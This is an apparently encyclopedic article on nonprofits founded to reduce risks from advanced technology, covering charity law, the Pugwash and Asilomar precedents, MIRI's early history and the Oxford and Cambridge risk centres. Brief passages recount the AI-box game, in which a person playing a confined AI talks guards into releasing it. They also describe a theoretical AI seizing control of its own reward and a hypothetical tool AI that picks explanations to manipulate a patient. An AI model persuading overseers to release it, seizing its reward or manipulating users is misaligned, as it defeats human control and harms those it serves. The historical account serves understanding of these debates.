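# Nonprofits founded to reduce the risks of advanced technology: their missions, their strategies and their influence on AI research

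## What these organisations are, and what came before them

Since 2000, philosophers, programmers and scientists have founded a small group of nonprofit organisations to keep advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), from causing a catastrophe. Some are research charities, others are institutes at universities such as Oxford and Cambridge, and several of the newest campaign for laws or for a halt to AI development. Their founders believe that a technology could kill or disempower most of humanity, and that the institutions that should be working on the danger neglect it. Companies earn money from the technology, governments respond to harms that voters can already see, and universities mostly reward work that fits an existing discipline.

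In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat the AI groups as an unusual branch of philanthropy. A small technical elite built it, without the kind of mass movement that climate campaigners have. Some of the harms that worry its members may appear only in the future, so they get little feedback on whether their strategies work. A malaria charity can count infections in the villages where it handed out bednets, but a group trying to prevent something that has never happened has nothing similar to count. Outsiders have to judge it by its arguments and by the research, rules and institutions it has brought about.

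### The main terms

An *existential risk* is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In notes from an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), the Oxford researcher Carl Shulman distinguishes existential risks from the wider class of global catastrophic risks. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, while a pathogen that killed everyone would be existential.

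How much the difference matters depends on how one values people who do not exist yet. Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Derek Parfit argue that an early end to humanity would be especially bad because the future could hold so many people. Others deny that it is bad if future people never come to exist. In the debate on climate change, the economist William Nordhaus objected that such concern for later generations would require people today to save and invest at rates they would never accept. Someone who agrees with Nordhaus can still worry about AI for the sake of people alive now.

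If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 1,000 every year, as the British government's Stern Review assumed in 2006, the chance of surviving *t* years would be 0.999 to the power *t*, or about 90 per cent after a century and 37 per cent after a thousand years. A lasting cut in the yearly risk is therefore worth far more than one safe decade. Shulman, however, expected the risk to fall over time and civilisation to last a million years. He singled out AI because a dangerous AI system would grow more capable after an initial disaster, whereas a nuclear winter grows less deadly as the years pass.

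*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a clinical trial as well as professionals do. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks, as chess programs already exceed grandmasters at chess. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. If a chatbot learns to flatter people because flattery earned it high ratings in training, that is a small failure of alignment. A *research norm* is a shared expectation, written or not, about what researchers should study, publish, disclose or refuse to do. Security researchers, for instance, usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public.

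### What the law lets a charity do

Most of the American groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity accepts limits on its political activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains those limits to Congress. A charity may freely do research, teach, publish nonpartisan analysis and discuss broad social questions. It may also testify when a legislature asks it to. It is lobbying when it presses legislators to pass or reject legislation, or urges the public to press them. An institute can therefore publish a study of how AI companies test their models without lobbying, as long as it doesn't ask readers to ring their senators about a bill.

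Lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, which the courts have never defined as a fixed percentage. A charity can choose a numerical test instead. It may then spend up to 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure on lobbying without being taxed, plus 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, this comes to $250,000, of which up to $62,500 may go on appeals to the public. The total cannot exceed $1 million, which a charity reaches at about $17 million of yearly spending. Chung cites an estimate that under 2 per cent of eligible charities have chosen this test. Private foundations, which draw their money from a few sources, cannot choose it and generally pay a 20 per cent tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

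A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all. Two churches and two religious nonprofits challenged this ban, which dates from 1954. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in March 2026, and they have appealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026).

Groups that want more political freedom can organise under section 501(c)(4), as "social welfare" organisations. They may lobby without limit and may take part in campaigns if campaigning is not their main activity. Their donors generally cannot deduct donations, but the groups need not name donors in their tax filings. Many causes have both a charity and a social welfare organisation, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in 1983 when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying.

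Political action committees (PACs) exist to influence elections. A person may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains. Super PACs, which date from 2010, may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Both must report their finances publicly.

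### Three kinds of polarisation

The ban on campaigning gives charities a legal reason to stay out of party politics. Many founders also wanted to stay out because they feared that their subject would split people into hostile camps before anyone had solved the underlying problem.

Around 2014, as newspapers reported warnings from celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, people became concerned about polarisation between AI researchers who took catastrophic risk seriously and those who thought it a distraction. The *AI safety community* worries mainly about severe or catastrophic harm, while the *AI ethics community* worries mainly about present harms such as bias and surveillance. Polarisation between these two communities had been building for some years and became an open dispute in 2023. Polarisation between political parties became a pressing concern from 2024, as legislators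 took up bills on the most powerful models and, later, PACs prepared for the 2026 elections.

The safety and ethics communities overlap. Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation and lost jobs among the concerns that people in both share.

### The models they inherited

Scientists had faced these choices before, over nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace the present institutes back to the atomic scientists of 1945. Both had a stake in this history, Beard as a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Bronson as head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so their judgements of success should be read with some caution.

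The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists came first. Physicists in Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, felt that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work", a phrase the Nuclear Museum quotes. Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith started the magazine in September 1945. A sister organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, settled in Washington to be near decision-makers, but the Bulletin's founders stayed in Chicago and wrote to warn citizens, because they believed that politicians act when the public presses them.

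In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a clock for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes, and from then on the clock's setting was a judgement on the state of the world. In 1991, after the Cold War, the hands stood at 17 minutes. In the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its board set them closer to midnight than ever before and listed AI among the dangers, alongside nuclear war, climate change and biological threats.

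The Doomsday Clock has succeeded in becoming famous, but its setting is a board's judgement rather than a measured probability, and nobody can test whether 85 seconds to midnight is right. Better evidence that public warnings can influence governments comes from the 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Sagan described it in a popular Sunday magazine before the paper appeared in the journal *Science*. Other scientists objected to the order of publication and to the crude modelling, and they still disagree about how much cooling a limited nuclear war would cause. Yet according to Beard and Bronson, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence" on ending proliferation. His remark does not prove that Sagan's warning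 led to the arms treaties of those years, but few campaigners have evidence of influence that is as strong.

Publicity was less useful for bringing American and Soviet scientists together. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists of all political views to meet and discuss the hydrogen bomb. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued ever since. Participants attend as individuals, never as government representatives, and talk in private. Many also advise their governments and bring ideas from the meetings back to them.

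Pugwash's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in preparing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and several later agreements. This modest claim is probably about right, since private talks leave little trace and nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without them. In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize between the conferences and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had led them.

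The Pugwash conferences struggled to stay neutral because of their early funder, Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate. Zaidi recounts the conflict in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, using both sides' papers. Eaton hosted the first meeting at his lodge in Pugwash and paid for the first three. He also campaigned loudly for friendship with the Soviet Union and, on television in 1958, compared the FBI to the Gestapo. Conservative commentators began to attack the scientists as well as Eaton, and one magazine wrote of his "Hogwash Conferences". In 1959, Eaton asked the organisers to endorse a Soviet disarmament proposal. Rabinowitch, by then a leader of Pugwash as well as editor of the Bulletin, refused, answering that the conferences could bring all scientists together only through "self-restraint in public statements".

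The Pugwash scientists stayed silent on policy, but the reputation of their patron, Eaton, still harmed them. The Ford Foundation turned down a request for money, partly because it found Pugwash too political. In 1960 the American organisers announced in the national press that Eaton would attend only as a guest from then on. They could do this because they had found other funders. Out of caution, the scientists also declined to run a joint programme with humanists and peace groups, so they kept their scientific authority but gave up a wider base of support.

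In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the risks of their own experiments. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg had published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards. Those who signed it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, so the delay would restrict their own research.

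The committee also proposed an advisory body at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, and an international meeting, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met for four days in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with laboratory containment that became stricter as the suspected hazard increased, with some experiments still off limits. The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

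The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA has appealed more than any other precedent to people who want AI researchers to govern themselves, and the Future of Life Institute met at the same site in 2017 to draw up principles for AI. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Their field was small and young, and one public agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded much of it and could attach conditions to its grants. Private companies were free to ignore the NIH rules, though many followed them. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left those questions to others.

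The Foresight Institute went further and wrote rules for a technology that did not yet exist. The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in California in 1986, the year Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* came out. Drexler argued that tiny machines would one day build objects molecule by molecule. Such machines could bring great wealth, but ones that copied themselves might spread out of control. Because he thought the technology was coming, he and Peterson wanted society to prepare early. Foresight held conferences, gave prizes for research and, after a workshop in 1999, published guidelines for developers. One rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could ensure this by making the replicator depend on a fuel not found in nature.

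Nobody built the machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not work as Drexler described, and most public money for nanotechnology went to new materials and chemistry, so the guidelines applied to almost no one. Writing rules early avoids a fight with an established industry, but it means guessing what that industry will look like.

Foresight also differed from the Bulletin and Pugwash in that its founders wanted the technology they warned about. Beard and Bronson find the same attitude behind many of the later institutes, whose founders believed that humanity needed powerful new technologies for a safer future and had to learn to develop them safely. This attitude was strongest in the first AI organisation, which Campos and Schiff describe as initially trying to speed up AGI. They date Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2003, but it opened in 2005.

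| Organisation | Year | Founders | First stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Speed the arrival of AGI for humanity's benefit |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Study existential risks and other large questions about humanity's future |
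| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Study the gravest threats to civilisation and ways to reduce them |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Study technological risks that could cause human extinction |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark | Support research and projects that safeguard life and offer hopeful visions of the future |
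| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Advance AI for the benefit of all humanity, free of the need to make a profit |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | Reduce society-wide risks from AI |
| METR (at first a team in the Alignment Research Center) | 2022 | Beth Barnes | Test whether the most capable AI models have dangerous abilities |
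| PauseAI | 2023 | Joep Meindertsma | Win a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems |

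## 2000–2012: an institute founded to build AI turns to its dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the US state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky, then 20, had skipped high school and taught himself about AI. The Atkinses supplied the money. Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean the creation of a mind smarter than any human one. Such a mind could design an even smarter one, and nobody could predict what would follow.

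The institute's tax return gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the institute kept this wording until 2006. The word "Friendly" makes the founders sound more cautious than they were. When Yudkowsky wrote down his programme in January 2000, he mostly cared about speed. Charities file their returns after the year ends, and by the spring of 2001 he was drafting a long paper on how to make AI benevolent.

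In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, with each version better at designing the next. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first. Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software, and companies would build an industry on it. He dropped this part within months because he now thought he understood seed AI well enough for a small private team to build it.

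Yudkowsky also planned how to prevent opposition to the project, noting that no group opposed it yet. He hoped to win over programmers and rich people in Silicon Valley while politicians and television producers paid no attention. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted his supporters to fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China. He doubted that the project could stay unnoticed for long. Two decades later, his organisation was asking governments to halt this kind of work.

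Yudkowsky chose a nonprofit so that the institute could receive foundation grants and tax-deductible gifts. In April 2001 he announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, so from its first year it tried both to build AI and to influence others who were building it.

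### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a teenager Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be moral. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, describes how he tried to prove it. Combined with his fear of nanotechnology, the argument went roughly as follows:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so this possibility gives no reason to hold back.
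3. If some are, a mind far more intelligent than ours is more likely than we are to discover which, and it will act on what it discovers.
4. If people wait, another technology may destroy humanity first.
5. Therefore people should build a superintelligence as soon as they can.

The third premise confuses knowing what is right with wanting to do it. Yudkowsky took about three years to see this. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he criticises his younger self for conceding points only when forced and for finding new justifications for the plan he already had.

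Yudkowsky first conceded that there might be no moral truth for a machine to find. Its behaviour would then depend on the goals its programmers gave it, so they needed to choose good ones. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he tried to work out how to design such goals. He argued that an AI's psychology would differ from a human's and that its designers could decide many of the differences. For example, people resent insults because they evolved as social animals, but a machine would feel resentment only if its design led it to. At this point, Friendly AI was a safeguard he had added to the old plan.

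He gave up the plan's central assumption when he stopped picturing a superintelligence as a wise person and began picturing it as an *optimisation process*, a system that searches for actions leading to some target. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate. On a faster computer it plays better, but it still plays to win, even against a child. Similarly, more intelligence would make an AI better at reaching its goals without improving the goals themselves. Some philosophers think that anyone who truly grasps a moral truth feels moved to act on it, but this would support the third premise only if it were true of every machine that people might build, including one designed only to maximise a factory's output.

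The last step concerned the consequences of a mistake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that he had been ready to press ahead without knowing that his design was safe. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the makers of a superintelligence might not survive their first one. He concluded that they would have to understand why the system was safe before they switched it on.

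Yudkowsky did not think locking an AI inside a computer would solve the problem, and he tried to show this with a game. He played the AI and typed messages to a volunteer, who was supposed to keep it confined. In March and July 2002 he talked two volunteers into letting him out, and in 2005 he did the same with Carl Shulman, later of Oxford. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it. Three games with people from his own circle are also weak evidence of how trained guards would respond.

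In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a Friendly AI. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He hoped this would keep the programmers from imposing their own morality and give rival groups less reason to fight over whose values the AI would follow. He did not know how to write it as a program.

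In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, with the final step in 2003. The institute dates its own turn to about the same time, while other accounts give 2005, the year it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. In April 2004 a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quoted the institute's website, which still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In 2008 the institute helped its director of research, Ben Goertzel, to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The accounts may disagree because the institute decided that safety had to come first but still hoped to build the AI.

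### A community before a research programme

In the years that followed, the institute did little research on Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, explained in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the danger. The institute had neither, so it set out to find donors and recruits.

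The most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Over the winter of 2005–2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers. Brandon Reinhart reviewed the institute's tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2000 that Silicon Valley millionaires would probably become the main source of money.

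The institute's main public event was the Singularity Summit, which it launched with the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University in May 2006 and held every year until 2012. Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a time of extremely fast technological progress, and he was much more optimistic about it than Yudkowsky. The Summits brought together people who disagreed about AI, and speakers talked about whatever interested them, so a visitor could leave without learning that the organisers thought AI might kill everyone. In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, writes that well-known speakers made the institute seem serious without endorsing its views.

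The 2010 Summit in San Francisco also helped DeepMind find one of its first investors, Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were starting the company in London with the aim of building AGI, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Researchers now use the term *capabilities externality* for this kind of side effect, where safety work also makes AI more powerful or speeds up its development. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, and Legg was himself worried about the dangers of AI. Still, helping an AGI company get started was probably one of the institute's most consequential acts in these years, even though it was trying to make AI researchers more careful.

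The Summits and the writing about AI were not attracting enough people who could think sensibly about the future, Muehlhauser explained in a comment on Fox's post. Yudkowsky therefore decided to teach people to reason better first and return to AI later. He began by writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and by April 2009 he had finished the "Sequences", a long series of essays on probability, self-deception and the nature of minds. In February 2009 he founded LessWrong, a site where readers could post their own essays and vote on each other's. A year later he began a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. According to the *Timeline*, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came across the institute through the novel.

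This worked well as recruitment. Many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows from 2009 onwards had found it through LessWrong, and the institute's 2011 strategic plan listed the site and its readers as a resource to cultivate. But people who had learned to think about AI from Yudkowsky's essays were unlikely to be his toughest critics.

Yudkowsky did get criticism from people close to him. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias* about how suddenly AI might overtake people, and neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky thought that one system could improve itself so quickly that its makers, or the system itself, would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and to spread among them through trade and copying, as earlier technologies had. If Hanson was right, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes,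 and the first AI's goals would matter less.

Goertzel, who had directed the institute's research until 2010, complained that year in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the institute had never properly made its case. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, and that anyone who wanted one would have to construct it themselves.

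The institute seems to have had some influence on AI researchers. The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and mentioned Yudkowsky. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, recalled that Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky reported that the theorist Marcus Hutter, after talking with the institute's staff, had accepted that his mathematical model of an ideal AI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. These people took the argument seriously, but nobody could point to a project that had changed its plans as a result.

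### Karnofsky's critique

Donors kept asking Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, about the institute. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not see it as a strong opportunity to do good, but that he planned to attend that year's Summit and learn more. He talked with the staff in 2011 and corresponded at length with Tallinn. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) was the most thorough criticism the institute had received. Karnofsky let Muehlhauser see a draft and posted the final version on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also commented on the draft.

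Karnofsky first argued that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if the institute did its best. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory and found no flaw, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values or expressed the right ones badly, or the AI might misunderstand the world, and by the institute's own reasoning one small error could be fatal. He added that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Muehlhauser mostly agreed, and answered that the institute had always said the problem was hard and that the important question was whether there was a safer alternative.

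Karnofsky argued that programmers could build AI as a *tool* rather than an *agent*. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. He thought a very capable tool could help people work out how to make a safe agent, and might do it so well that all earlier work on Friendly AI became useless. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on this option.

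In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that a powerful tool would need much the same safety work as an agent, because it would have to model its user and choose which explanations to give. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader: a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Asking for plans that people can understand does not solve this problem, because the program may choose explanations for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky said the institute had not discussed tools because AI researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions, and few had proposed this one.

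Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more useful. A system administrator made a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Once a program of his answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer so that he no longer had to deal with it. AI companies later did much the same with their chatbots. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could begin by answering questions, but he underestimated how much people would want it to act for them.

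His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific conditions. Friendly AI theory would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly and in a form that the theory fitted. Before then, more limited programs might change the world so much that the theory became irrelevant. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Muehlhauser replied that the case for the research did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted, that research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and that hardly anyone was doing it. He added that a team of specialists would also learn which research was likely to stay useful.

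This argument was better than the one about a sudden jump, but it made a weaker case for the Singularity Institute because many organisations could study how to make machines do what people want. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's reply, Karnofsky wrote that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

Karnofsky did not find the team impressive. It had few strong endorsements, and he doubted that even Thiel and Kurzweil shared its views. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to prove it. They had also set themselves few goals that an outsider could check, and much of their work had little visible connection with AI. A former contractor had stolen $118,803 in 2009, and Karnofsky thought the institute had said too little about the theft.

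Supporters often told Karnofsky that the cause deserved money even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. If a gift had one chance in a billion of saving 10 trillion future lives, for example, the expected gain would be 10,000 lives, more than almost any medical charity could offer. Philosophers call this kind of argument *Pascal's mugging*, and Karnofsky rejected it. Muehlhauser said that the institute did not rely on it either, because its staff thought the probability was far from tiny. The two sides therefore disagreed about the probability, and neither had much evidence for its view.

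Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could give to a better organisation later. Muehlhauser thought repairing the institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had staff, donors and experience.

The institute hardly defended itself on its organisational faults. Muehlhauser said that many of the fixes came straight from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and that when he rang the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it. He said the theft had come up at a board meeting, where the board decided to report it even though the news would put donors off. By 2012 three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts, and Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper so that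 an accountant could audit the books. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser described the institute as "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

Muehlhauser had started many of these repairs in 2011, before the critique, and was already saying that the institute should move from promoting the singularity to research. Karnofsky probably sped up these changes and made them harder to abandon.

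### A new name and a turn to mathematics

The institute now began to give up its public activities. In 2012 it turned its work on reasoning into a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training workshops. That December, Singularity University announced that it was buying the Summit. Kurzweil had helped to found the Californian university in 2008 to teach people about new technologies, and outsiders often confused it with the institute. According to Fox, Singularity University also bought the whole "Singularity" brand, which avoided a possible dispute over the name.

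On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Fox liked the new name because it also dropped "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had embarrassed the software industry since AI failed to deliver on its promises around 1990. He admitted that the name could suit any AI laboratory. MIRI's new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and it still allowed for building such an intelligence "as necessary". In 2014 MIRI decided to leave most outreach to others.

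Its new research began with a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. If an AI can rewrite its own program but accepts only changes that it can prove safe, it must trust its own kind of reasoning before it can approve a successor that reasons the same way. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski had shown that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a version of "this sentence is false".

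Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, and others at MIRI tried to get around Tarski's result by replacing truth with probability. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to each sentence φ, including sentences about its own probabilities. If P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly, and this small uncertainty is enough to avoid the contradiction. The result was mathematics that outsiders could check, which Karnofsky had found lacking, but it was far from any AI that people were building. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Christiano was still developing the idea almost a year later. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he would next write down the open problems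 in Friendly AI, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft.

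## 2005–2013: university centres and the case for academic study

While Yudkowsky recruited readers through blogs and Harry Potter fan fiction, a few academics tried to make human extinction a subject that universities would pay people to study. Professors and civil servants who did not read LessWrong might still read a journal article or attend a conference in Oxford. Between 2005 and 2012, these academics and their allies founded two university centres and an independent think tank.

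### Oxford's three-year project

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, was writing about existential risks by 2001. He was a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits, and he worried that a catastrophe would come first. He was working in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he learnt that James Martin, an entrepreneur in information technology, planned to fund research on the future there. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift until then. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, and a small part of the money went to his new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

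The grant covered three years. Later extensions brought it to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and admits that his account is not unbiased. On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

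Martin's money paid for very few people. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they had to seek academic grants, which usually go to established subjects. Their first major project was therefore an EU-funded study of human enhancement, in which the Oxford team examined the ethics of improving memory and other mental abilities. The institute produced 40 journal papers in its first 20 months or so, but Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done more to satisfy the grants than to further the institute's mission.

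Its main early work on catastrophe was a conference in 2008 and a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference, so academics heard about dangerous AI alongside other threats.

The researchers also worked on how to reason about events that have never happened. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined the calculations behind assurances that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the chance of a mistake in such a calculation can be much larger than the risk it is meant to measure. The full probability of disaster is

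P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the calculation. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have made a serious mistake. If the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total comes to about one in a million, a thousand times the official figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small numbers. But nobody knows what to put in for the risk if the calculation is flawed, so the formula cannot show that a danger is large.

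In the same year, Bostrom, Ćirković and Sandberg also warned that a long record of survival is less reassuring than it seems. Whether deadly events are common or rare, people can look back only on a history that their species survived. The three researchers called this bias the "anthropic shadow".

### A think tank and a centre at Cambridge

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett came to the subject from risk analysis, the field that estimates the chance and severity of accidents. They first discussed founding the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) at a professional meeting in 2010, according to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, and launched it in 2011. GCRI is legally a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, so donors can deduct their gifts. It has no university backing. GCRI's mission is to "develop the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats",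 and its founders wanted to connect scholars with decision-makers in government and industry.

One of its first studies estimated the yearly probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum explained that the estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how likely people are to act on a false alarm. If careful analysts cannot narrow down the risk from weapons that have existed since 1945, estimates of the risk from future AI deserve even less confidence.

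Baum paid more attention than the Oxford philosophers did to what officials would accept. He thought governments would be more willing to prepare for global catastrophes if the measures also helped in droughts and hurricanes. He later studied how to persuade AI researchers to choose safer designs, and how to reconcile people who worry about different harms.

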